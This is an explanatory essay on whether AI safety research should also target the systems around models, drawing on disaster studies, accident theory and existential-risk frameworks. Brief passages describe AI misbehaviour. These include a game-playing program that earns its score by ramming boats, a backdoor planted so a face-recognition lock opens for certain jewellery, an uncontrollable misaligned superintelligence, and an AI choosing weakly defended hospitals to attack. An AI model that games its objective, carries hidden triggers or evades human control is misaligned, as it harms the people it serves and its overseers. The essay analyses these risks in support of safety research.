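# The argument that AI safety research should reduce hazards in the systems around models

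## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it focuses on the models themselves. Researchers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, attack it to see where it breaks, or try to work out what it has learned. Some researchers argue that safety work should also address the conditions around the model. The same model can do little harm in one place and a lot in another, depending on how secure the computers around it are, how sensibly the institutions in charge of it make decisions, and whether the states and companies that use it are in conflict. These researchers argue that some safety effort should go toward improving those conditions, because they can be improved and safety researchers have skills that would help. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*,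 included a version of this argument in a research agenda for machine learning and called the resulting work systemic safety.

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The harm a model does depends on its surroundings as well as on the model.
2. People can change those surroundings so that the harm is smaller.
3. Safety researchers can help them do it.
4. Therefore some safety effort should go to the surroundings.

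The steps don't quite establish the conclusion, even though hardly anybody would dispute step 1 and the word "some" makes step 4 a modest claim. Safety researchers could help with many worthwhile things, and an hour they spend on a hospital's computers is an hour they don't spend on models. The argument also needs the premise that at least some effort would prevent more harm if it went to the systems around models instead of the models themselves. That premise is much harder to show than any of those listed.

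Step 3 is also weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and his co-authors kept to jobs for machine learning, such as detecting network intruders or forecasting political events, because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, includes a much wider range of measures, such as improving ventilation in buildings, stockpiling masks, and even reducing inequality and improving mental health, since fewer people might then want to use AI to cause harm. These measures could well make the world safer, but machine learning researchers may not have much to add on subjects like ventilation.

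### The model and the work on it

A machine learning model is a computer program that has learned its task from data, without anyone writing out the rules. Training gradually adjusts a great many numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs on the training examples are good. The weights are almost unreadable, so even the developer can't simply inspect them to see what the model will do in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI system" for one or more models together with other components, such as a chat window, that make them usable.

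Three kinds of safety work come up constantly, and Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of each. Alignment is work on the goals a model pursues. The goal a designer writes down is usually a stand-in for what she wants, so a model can achieve the written goal without doing what she wants. In one boat-racing game, for example, a learning program got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

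Robustness is research on whether a model still behaves well in unusual conditions or under attack. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on somebody's shirt.

Monitoring is work on detecting problems. It includes catching people who misuse a model, telling operators when to distrust its output, and finding abilities or planted flaws that the developer doesn't know about. An attacker might plant a flaw by training a face-recognition lock to open for anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Monitoring already extends slightly beyond the model, because an alarm is useless if the operator has heard so many false alarms that she ignores them all.

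### A wet floor in a care home

The terms for the systems around models come from disaster research and safety engineering. Hendrycks's textbook explains them using a slippery floor, an example that can illustrate all of the terms if the floor is in a care home.

A *hazard* is a source of danger, here the wet floor. Hazards vary in how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A slicker floor makes a fall more likely, while a marble floor makes the fall worse than a carpeted one would. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. It increases with the number of residents who cross the floor and the time the floor takes to dry. *Vulnerability* is how susceptible they are to harm from the hazard. A resident with brittle bones is more likely to break a hip than a visiting grandson who takes the same fall. *Ability to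 cope* is the capacity to respond to harm and recover from it, which here includes having a nurse on duty and a decent hospital nearby.

A care home manager can reduce the hazard of a wet corridor floor by mopping it, reduce exposure by closing the corridor, reduce vulnerability by giving the frailest residents padded hip protectors, and improve the home's ability to cope by keeping a nurse on the night shift. A wet floor in a corridor that nobody uses is still a hazard, but it poses no risk. A common rule of thumb for estimating risk is therefore to multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and sometimes to divide by ability to cope.

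The floor is also part of a *sociotechnical system*, which is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure that use it or depend on it. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI risk, emphasises how these parts depend on one another. The care home has floor polish, mops, a cleaner, a rota, and a manager who may have cut the cleaning hours. Suppose the manager buys a sensor that beeps when it detects a spill, and the cleaner, who used to check the corridor every hour, stops checking. If the sensor misses the kinds of spill that the cleaner used to catch, the home can have more falls than before, even though the sensor works as its maker intended. This is roughly what Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) mean in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* when they call safety an emergent property, one that comes from the way the parts work together and that nobody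 can find by inspecting one part. They call a danger that comes from management, safety culture or other social factors a systemic hazard.

They also sort AI risks by scope. Some risks concern whether an individual AI system operates safely. Others concern the organisation that runs it, where staff may tire of alarms, thieves may steal the model, or competition may lead it to neglect safety. The widest risks, such as an arms race, concern society and its institutions. In the argument, "surroundings" means the organisation and society. A filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers is technically outside the model, but it changes the model's output, so it is more natural to count it with work on the model.

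The wet floor analogy needs some care when applied to AI, because the literature gives the model two different roles. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, the machine learning system is crossing the floor. Robustness helps it as youth helps a pedestrian, and systemic safety corresponds to a fan that dries the floor. The textbook's summary of systemic safety describes the aim as making societies more robust against harms that AI systems might cause, so there society is crossing the floor and the model is closer to the water.

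Both pictures can fit a single incident. For example, thieves might break into an AI company through insecure software, copy a model, and use it to attack a hospital. The model is vulnerable during the theft, and the hospital is vulnerable during the attack. Tighter security at the company and better backups at the hospital both count as work on the surroundings, but they have little else in common. It therefore helps to specify what is vulnerable, and to what.

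Even common words such as "exposure" and "vulnerability" have different meanings in different fields. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), part of the official vocabulary for disaster work that the United Nations adopted that year, defines exposure by location, as people, housing and infrastructure in places prone to a hazard. This definition fits floods better than software, since a model can reach anything on the same network. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) includes social and economic conditions as well as physical ones, whereas Bengio and colleagues use the word only for a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit, which excludes weaknesses such as brittle bones. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, treats exposure as one component of vulnerability. A finding about vulnerability in one of these senses may not apply to another.

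The term "ability to cope" is less problematic. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) adds that coping takes awareness, resources and good management in normal times as well as during a disaster, so the home has to hire the night nurse before anybody falls.

### What counts as a catastrophe

It seems better to define a catastrophe by the size of the harm, as something on the scale of a whole society, and leave the causes open. There is no sharp threshold. The UN definition, which PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* repeats, describes a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale" that results when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. Because that definition includes interaction with the surroundings, it would make step 1 true of every disaster by definition, and no case could count as evidence for it.

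The most severe disasters are existential catastrophes, which Hendrycks and Mazeika describe as permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. The 2021 paper barely discusses them directly, and Hendrycks later explained in a jointly written forum post that much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. Ability to cope does not help after a loss that nobody can recover from, so lessons from floods and blackouts, where coping is mostly a matter of recovery, may not apply.

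The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, groups catastrophic AI risks into four categories on its *AI Safety Research* page: malicious use, AI race dynamics, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Races and organisations are surroundings in the sense above. The list shows how this group of researchers thinks about the problem, but not how much of the danger falls under each category.

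### Three claims in one

"The surroundings matter" can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence, and people switch between them without noticing. It can mean that the surroundings affect the harm, that they matter as much as the models do, or that the next hour or grant for safety work should go to them.

The causal claim is the easiest to support. Supporting it requires cases in which the hazard stays about the same but the surroundings and the harm differ. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* describes two Pacific typhoons from 2013, both in the top category. Lekima, in October, had winds of about 240 kilometres per hour and did no harm to people or property. Haiyan, in November, reached 315 and affected 11 million people. The comparison is imperfect because Haiyan was stronger, but Lekima would have hurt nobody at 315 either if nobody was in its path. For AI,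 the equivalent evidence would be the same model, or two of similar ability, used in a well-defended setting and a badly defended one.

The claim that surroundings matter as much as models needs far more support than the causal claim. Say a resident of 85 slips on a wet floor and breaks her hip. On a dry floor she wouldn't have fallen, and at 25 she would probably have only bruised herself. We can't say how much the water mattered compared with her age until we specify which changes are being considered. The water looks very important if the floor could go from soaked to dry, but much less important if it could only go from soaked to damp. Similarly, comparing surroundings with models requires an estimate of how far each could realistically improve and how much harm each improvement would prevent. A list of incidents in which weak security or bad management played a part, however long, supports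 only the causal claim.

The claim about the next unit of effort also needs different evidence: what the work costs, how quickly it makes progress, how many people are already doing it, and who would do it otherwise. A cause doesn't have to be the largest to deserve that effort. Even if water is the main cause of falls in the care home, three cleaners may already be mopping while nobody has put out a warning sign, and then the next five minutes should go on the sign. Conversely, old age might be the biggest factor of all, but effort spent on it would be wasted because the manager can't change it.

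An appendix to the 2021 agenda contains an argument of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues gave twelve research problems one to three dots each for importance (how much risk progress would reduce), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress to expect). Machine learning for cybersecurity was the only problem with three dots for both neglectedness and tractability. It got two for importance. The other systemic problem, better-informed decision making, got two in all three categories. The five problems with three dots for importance all belong to monitoring or alignment. So the grades supported putting more work into cyber defence because it was neglected and tractable, but they did not support the idea that surroundings matter as much as models. If anything, they slightly favoured the view that surroundings matter less.

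These grades were judgements, and the paper called its table a rough sketch. It also warned that if the whole field followed such grades, the neglected problems would quickly become crowded. Advice to work on cyber defence can therefore be good for one researcher but bad if a thousand follow it. The grades also date from 2021, so anyone relying on the neglectedness column in 2026 has to count the researchers again first.

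## Before 2021: how disaster, accident and existential-risk research looked beyond the hazard

The idea that harm depends on a hazard's surroundings as well as the hazard itself is much older than AI safety. Geographers developed it for floods and earthquakes, and sociologists and engineers developed their own versions for reactors and ferries. By 2018, some researchers who study threats to human survival had begun to borrow from this work. The evidence is strongest for earthquakes and gets weaker as the subject gets closer to AI.

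### From acts of nature to vulnerable people

Until the mid-1970s, many researchers treated disasters as accidents of nature. Bad luck became harder to believe as an explanation because disasters were so much worse in poor countries than in rich ones (Faas 2016). In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published an article calling on their colleagues to take the "naturalness" out of natural disasters. An earthquake is natural, but whether a house collapses in one depends partly on its builder, its owner and whether anyone inspected it.

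The risk equation dates from the same years, though it came more from engineers than from social critics. In July 1979 the UN's disaster relief office, UNDRO, invited experts on earthquakes, storms and volcanoes to Geneva, partly because UN agencies used terms inconsistently. UNDRO's handbooks, for example, used "vulnerability" for roughly what a colleague at UNESCO called "risk". UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979) gives the meeting's proposed definitions. Natural hazard is the probability that a damaging event happens in a given area within a given period. Vulnerability is the share of something that would be lost in an event of a given size, from 0 for no damage to 1 for total loss. "Elements at risk" are the people, buildings, services and businesses in the area, which is close to what later writers call exposure. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss.

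Say a town has 1,000 similar houses, and each year there is a 2% chance of an earthquake that would destroy a fifth of each house's value. The expected loss from such an earthquake is 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000, or four houses' worth a year. The town can't change the 2%, but stronger walls would lower the 0.2, and a planning rule that keeps houses off the worst ground would lower the 1,000.

People who wanted fewer earthquake deaths had to work on exposure, vulnerability and the ability to cope, because nobody can prevent earthquakes. But AI developers can change the model, so disaster researchers' shift away from the hazard is not much of a reason for AI researchers to do the same.

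The Geneva experts treated vulnerability as something an engineer could estimate for a wall. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of their book *At Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues defined it as the characteristics and situation of a person or group that affect their capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a natural hazard. They compare two people who live on slopes prone to landslides. An executive in Topanga Canyon, near Los Angeles, lives there because he likes the view. He can pay for good engineering, and if a landslide destroys his house anyway, he has insurance and somewhere else to stay. A casual labourer in a hillside slum in Rio de Janeiro lives there because she has to be near work. A landslide could take her home, clothes and tools, and no bank would lend her the money to replace them.

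Wisner and colleagues shortened the relationship to R = H × V, folding exposure into the other terms, and called it a "pseudo-equation". Risk is zero if either hazard or vulnerability is zero. But nobody can score debt, caste and immigration status from 0 to 1 the way an engineer can score a wall, so the equation had become a reminder of which factors to consider.

They also had a statistical argument. By general agreement at the time, earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, but disasters and the losses from them had increased, so the cause had to be social, with population growth as part of it. Better reporting explained some of the increase, though in their view not all of it. (Climate scientists would now reject the premise for heatwaves and heavy rain.)

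*Social Production of Disasters and Disaster Social Constructs* (2018) describes this way of thinking as the general view among social scientists. It is also official UN language. In 1979 the experts had defined risk as the loss due to "a particular natural phenomenon". UNDRR's *Definition* of disaster, which the General Assembly adopted in February 2017, drops the word "natural" and includes surrounding conditions as well as the hazard. Its notes also cover disasters that emerge gradually, such as droughts and epidemics. Practice seems to have changed less. Nearly fifty years after the 1976 article, von Meding and Chmutina (2023) still described the approach centred on hazards and technological solutions as dominant. They also thought that the concept of vulnerability needed rethinking.

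### Haiti and Chile, 2010

Two earthquakes that happened six weeks apart are a favourite illustration of the argument. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* sets them side by side under the headings of hazard, exposure and vulnerability:

| | Haiti, 12 January 2010 | Chile, 27 February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 35 km |
| Distance of epicentre from a large city | 25 km (Port-au-Prince) | 105 km (Concepción) |
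| People in the affected region | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| GDP per person, 2009 | $674 | $10,142 |
| Deaths | 222,570 | 562 |
| Damage, in 2015 dollars | $8.7 billion | $32.7 billion |

The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, yet the recorded death toll in Haiti was about 400 times higher, in a region with a third as many people. Florida International University attributes this mainly to building standards and whether builders follow them. Haiti had almost no rules that took earthquakes into account. Most buildings were cinder block and concrete, and people who worried about natural hazards at all worried about hurricanes. Port-au-Prince had also grown from about 800,000 people in the early 1980s to about 2.5 million. Chile had inspections and a building code that one American engineer, interviewed in Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, considered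 comparable to California's.

Chile's standards saved lives more than property. *Natural disasters and indicators of social cohesion* reports that about 370,000 homes were damaged or destroyed and that losses came to 17% of Chile's GDP. Haiti's losses, by comparison, exceeded its entire GDP.

The comparison has several problems, starting with the Haitian death toll. Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013), in *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, surveyed 1,197 households in Port-au-Prince a year after the earthquake and found 24 deaths per 1,000 people. Applying that rate to the affected population gave them a total between 49,033 and 86,555, far below the official figure, whose method nobody has documented. Their own figure may be too low, because a household survey misses households in which everybody died. If their estimate is right, Haiti still had roughly 90 to 150 times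 as many deaths as Chile. Wisner and colleagues warn more generally that a government that wants aid has reason to overstate its losses, and they note that even in the United States, counts of the deaths from the 1994 Northridge earthquake range from 33 to over 150.

A harder problem is that magnitude describes the energy released at the source, whereas people die from the shaking where they are. Chile's earthquake was deeper and began offshore, and shaking weakens with both vertical and horizontal distance. Very large earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, as a geophysicist explained to Lovett. These spread over a wider area but add little to the faster vibrations, at about one per second, that are best at knocking down walls. The factor of 500 therefore greatly overstates the hazard to people in Chile.

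Accounts differ on how hard the cities shook. Salon's *Chile was ready for quake, Haiti wasn't* (2010) cites the US Geological Survey for "violent" to "extreme" shaking in eight Haitian cities and towns, including the capital, and nothing above "severe" in urban Chile. Florida International University, citing the same agency, lists both Port-au-Prince and Concepción as "severe", with worse shaking only in places nearer the Haitian epicentre. If the university's figures are right, two large cities had very different results from similar shaking, which is nearly a comparison with the hazard held constant. If Salon's are right, stronger shaking explains part of the gap. The university's figures are probably better, because Salon published on the day of the Chilean earthquake, but the difference matters enough that it would be unwise to rely on either.

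Two other earthquakes, both near Christchurch in New Zealand, help to separate the factors. The first, of magnitude 7.1, struck in September 2010 and killed nobody. Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake* (2010) attributes this partly to construction standards and partly to luck, because the masonry fell into empty streets at 4.35 on a Saturday morning. NZHistory's *Magnitude 7.1 earthquake rocks Canterbury* reports that five months later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck about 10 km from the city centre, at lunchtime on a Tuesday, and killed 185 people. The second earthquake was smaller and the building rules were much the same, but it was closer to the city and the streets were full.

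Haiti had another large earthquake in 2021, with a magnitude of 7.2, that struck 120 km from Port-au-Prince. Interconnected Risks' *Haiti earthquake* reports that little in the country had changed since 2010, yet about 2,200 people died, a hundredth of the official toll in 2010. The obvious explanation is the distance from the capital. Location can therefore make a huge difference even when a country's buildings and government stay about as bad as they were, so the 400-fold gap between Haiti and Chile can't be used to measure the effect of a building code.

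The cleanest evidence may come from Doocy and colleagues' survey, because everyone in it lived in one metropolitan area and experienced the same earthquake. Among people from buildings with more than one storey, 33 in 1,000 died, compared with 19 in 1,000 from single-storey homes. The odds of death were still about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for age and crowding. Household education made no significant difference. A factor of two is much smaller than a factor of 400, but it is easier to believe because the hazard varied less. The result also suggests that vulnerability isn't just poverty, since people in a two-storey concrete house aren't obviously poorer than those in a single-storey home.

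Together, these cases are good evidence that surroundings affect harm. Florida International University calls building standards the key to the difference between Haiti and Chile. That could well be true, but comparing the two earthquakes can't establish it, because they also differed in depth, distance and time of day.

### Why organisations have accidents

The danger in a nuclear plant comes from the system that people built and run, rather than from outside it as with an earthquake, so the plant is a closer parallel to an AI company.

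The most pessimistic account is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. It begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because its light had gone out, but the light only showed that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made it look as if the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. None of the faults was unusual, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

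Perrow thought two features of a system made such accidents likely. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack, so trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so one department can have serious problems for a year without disrupting the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow argued that such systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

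Adding safety devices may not help, because each new device brings new interactions. Management also faces a contradiction, because tight coupling requires strict central rules so that everybody reacts at once in the same way, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow advised giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons altogether.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all of which had far fewer accidents than expected. The group called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flight operations if he sees something wrong. When the deck gets busy, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, then returns to the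 formal chain of command when things calm down. This is a decent answer to Perrow's contradiction, since an organisation can apparently be centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he reported many more close calls than the public record had suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly, so it sent pilots to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them taking off. The danger came from a device meant to make the weapons safer, much as Perrow would have predicted.

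Sagan's cases give reason not to be complacent, but they don't settle the dispute. Perrow can still say that a safe organisation hasn't had its accident yet. The Berkeley group picked organisations because they were successful, so it's hard to know how many failed organisations had the same habits. Carriers launch and land aircraft thousands of times, and their crews learn from each attempt. An AI company training a new kind of model has no comparable record, which limits what it can copy from carriers.

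The British psychologist James Reason offered a more practical model, in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, slips by the people on the job, and others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses that managers or designers created long before. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the captain also had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut, the company had turned down its captains' requests for one, and the officers, in a hurry to leave, assumed the doors were closed unless somebody told them otherwise.

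Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss one problem in ten, and they fail independently, one problem in a thousand gets through all three. If one rushed timetable causes all the misses, the figure could be close to one in ten. A manager who judges safety by counting the layers can therefore badly overestimate it. Reason's picture gives little help in finding the holes beforehand, although an investigator can nearly always find some after a disaster.

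Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected that explaining accidents by failures and holes leaves out those in which nothing breaks. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft during its descent. Most likely, the sensors in its legs gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as sensors of that kind do and the software followed its specification, but nobody had considered the two together.

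In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a thermostat or a person, needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback, and a reasonably accurate idea of whatever it controls. She applies this at every level from operators to legislatures. A pilot controls an aircraft. The airline's managers control how pilots work through training, schedules and budgets. A regulator controls the airline through licences and inspections, but lacks the feedback it needs if it never receives incident reports. A legislature controls the regulator. An accident means that control was inadequate somewhere in this structure, because a person or device didn't act, took an unsafe action, acted too late, or stopped too soon.

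Leveson had argued for years that safety is an emergent property before Hendrycks and Mazeika said so in 2022. Her approach also makes the line between a model and its surroundings less important, because it focuses on which unsafe events somebody has to prevent and whether that person has the authority and information to do it. Engineers have mostly judged her methods by whether they find dangers that older methods overlook, which is easier to check than whether they prevent accidents.

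### Boring apocalypses

People who study existential risk had mostly organised their subject by hazard, treating asteroids, pandemics and other threats separately. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected that this leaves out slower and duller ways for a civilisation to end, the "boring apocalypses" of the title. A global nuclear war could wipe out humanity on its own, but a modest shock might also do so if society had already become fragile. Research on past civilisations suggests that small shocks can bring down a weak system.

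They took their formula from disaster studies, citing *At Risk* among other works:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this shows how the variables are related and is not mathematically valid, so it can't be used for calculations. The hazard is what kills people, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it, and exposure is where the two meet. They then apply the word "existential" to different terms. With an existential hazard, such as a physics experiment that makes the whole region of space uninhabitable, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and the only option is to address the hazard directly. With an existential vulnerability, the hazard can be so minor that nobody notices it.

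They sort vulnerabilities into four kinds, according to how people come to have them:

- *Ontological* vulnerability comes with being human. People need food, water and air almost continuously, and their bodies only work under the existing laws of physics. Law and policy can do little about this.
- *Passive* vulnerability comes from failing to act. The lack of an asteroid defence programme is an example.
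- *Active* vulnerability is a by-product of things people do. Manufacturers put chips with the same security flaws into computers all over the world, and farmers everywhere plant the same few staple crops, which one engineered disease could wipe out.
- *Intentional* vulnerability is one that somebody keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may find a flaw in the software that runs a power grid and say nothing, because it hopes to use the same flaw against a rival. Nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning are another example, since their owners accept a higher chance of an accident in return for stronger deterrence.

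The passive, active and intentional kinds of vulnerability correspond roughly to omission, negligence and intent in law, and each suggests a different remedy. Fixing an omission may take money, and fixing negligence may take a liability rule. If somebody wants the vulnerability to exist, offering to fix it won't help until the incentive changes. Liu and colleagues also divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones, and they classify exposure similarly.

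AI falls into more than one category of the scheme. Liu and colleagues describe it as a technology that poses existential hazards, but they also list misaligned AI among the intentional vulnerabilities and AI among the indirect exposures. They say that shared infrastructure such as the internet might also be an exposure instead of a vulnerability. This overlap is acceptable in a checklist meant to keep people from forgetting things, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to measure the factors separately and multiply them.

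Liu and colleagues apply their approach to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. They write that researchers at the time saw the main danger as a machine whose goals differed from humanity's and which people could neither persuade nor control. Those researchers therefore studied when such a machine might arrive, whether it could rapidly improve itself, and how to align its goals. Liu and colleagues call this work worthwhile and necessary, but they argue that superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe without being required for one. Ordinary AI surveillance could help catch somebody engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government choose its targets, or weaken deterrence by revealing the location of hidden nuclear weapons. Job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might not be catastrophes themselves, but they could damage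 international relations so much that states could no longer cooperate against catastrophic dangers.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how likely any of this is. A danger can be one of many and still account for most of the risk. In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues also leave open whether superintelligence belongs with the extreme hazards that make vulnerability and exposure nearly irrelevant. Their examples of those hazards come from physics and from the idea that the universe is a simulation somebody might switch off. If a superintelligence could overcome every human defence, it would seem to belong on the list, and by the paper's own reasoning, researchers would then have to return to the hazard itself. But if good defences could slow or contain it, vulnerability and exposure would still matter.

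It does warn about moral hazard, a term from insurance for the way protection against a loss can make people less careful to avoid it. Liu and colleagues worry that governments unwilling to make difficult changes will adopt a simple technical measure, such as producing more vaccines or subsidising technical research on AI safety, and consider the matter closed. People could then feel safer while the world becomes more fragile.

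This is plausible, but they offer no case in which it happened, and the same worry applies to work on the surroundings. Geographers have long observed that a new levee encourages people to build on the flood plain behind it, so a flood that gets over the top destroys more. Liu and colleagues describe something similar in New Orleans, where the US government spent billions on rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina although the city remained unsafe. If hospitals and power grids became better at withstanding cyberattacks, AI companies might feel freer to release models that help attackers. Liu and colleagues admit that attempts to reduce vulnerability could create new risks.

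### Spread, failure and incentives

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) also looks beyond the hazard, dividing a global catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and failures of prevention or mitigation. When a large asteroid hits, for example, nobody has the technology to deflect it, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails because crops don't get enough sunlight.

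This scheme is useful because it shows where different hazards do their damage in the same way. Asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without it would help with all of them. Avin and colleagues also include "digital resilience" as an example strategy, because a cyberattack could spread through hospitals, mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication. Making computers harder to disrupt would help whether the cause was an AI, a criminal or a mistake. They caution that a measure doesn't deserve priority merely because it applies to several risks. Its priority also depends on how probable those risks are, how well the measure works, and what it costs.

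They draw on the Sendai Framework, the agreement on reducing disaster risk that 187 UN members adopted in 2015, for the human side. Their example is the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. They don't adopt all of disaster practice, because they say recovery, compensation and rebuilding are inadequate against threats that leave little time to react and no second chance. They also never filled in the third part of their classification, which covers failures of prevention and mitigation, because it would have split each scenario into too many varieties. That part would have held most of the detail about a hazard's surroundings.

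The account that dealt most directly with AI was *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). People in AI policy usually sorted risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person or one machine. But often another person in the same position would have done much the same thing. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They call this the structural perspective, and *structural risk* is risk that arises from the incentives and relations between actors.

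Structure and technology can affect each other. The article's historical example of technology affecting structure is the European railways before the First World War. Timetables were so closely interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the article acknowledges. The comparable worry about AI concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to find hidden missiles and submarines, even a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

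They illustrate the effect of structure on technology with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision would not have removed the pressure on the engineers, who feared that too much sudden braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

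The Uber case is the best AI evidence in this literature because it concerns a real death and a known decision. It also shows how blurry the categories are. One stubborn engineer, or a chief executive who asked about the brakes, might have saved the pedestrian, so a defender of the accident perspective could fairly cite it too. The structural reading would be stronger if many companies under similar pressure made similar choices, but one crash can't show that. The nuclear scenario had even less evidence behind it in 2019, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible it was.

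### What AI researchers could borrow by 2021

A machine learning researcher who read this research in 2021 could have learned to ask what would happen if the same model were released into a better defended world, as a seismologist might ask what a Haitian earthquake would do in New Zealand. She could have learned from accident research to report near misses, to be somewhat suspicious of safety layers that share a weakness, and to ask who has the authority to stop a release. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have added the pressures on that person to her questions.

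She could not have drawn on a finding that such measures reduce catastrophic risk from AI, because nobody had one. The survey in Port-au-Prince counted the damage from one earthquake in different surroundings, and there was no comparable study for AI. Unlike an earthquake, a human attacker using AI can pick the least protected hospital, and a capable enough AI might do so by itself. A measure that protects most hospitals could therefore prevent less harm than the earthquake evidence suggests.

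This research also included little on trade-offs. Wisner et al. quote a colleague's complaint that it is easy to compare a place before and after a disaster, but the useful comparison is between the place with the disaster and without it. The argument for moving AI researchers from models to the systems around them needed the same kind of comparison, between what a year of work would achieve on network security and what it would achieve on the model. Disaster researchers had never had to make that choice, because they could not make a fault line safer.

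## 2021: the machine learning safety agenda turns to the environment of deployment

In September 2021, four machine learning researchers raised that choice within their own field. Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was one of his advisers. Nicholas Carlini, at Google Brain, was known for breaking other people's defences against attacks on models, and John Schulman was a co-founder of OpenAI. The four called their paper a roadmap. For each problem, they explained why it mattered and listed projects a researcher could start on. They wanted the field to think about safety as bridge builders do, pointing out that nobody asks for a "safe bridge" because everyone assumes a bridge will be safe.

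Steinhardt and Schulman had also worked on an earlier list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design. One of its examples was a household cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid doing so. The 2021 list would also cover a burglar who takes control of the robot through the owner's home network. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws much the same contrast, describing the 2016 paper as mostly about alignment and robustness and the 2021 paper as wider in scope.

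The four problems on the 2021 list are robustness, monitoring, alignment and the environment in which people use the model. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew them as slices of Swiss cheese, like James Reason's layers of defence, and argued that safety requires work on all four. A criminal can break into the computer running a model with good goals, and securing that computer wouldn't fix a model with bad ones. This is a decent reason for the field to cover all four problems, but it doesn't help one researcher choose between them, because the drawing doesn't show how big the holes are or how much a year's work would shrink them.

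### From "external" to "systemic"

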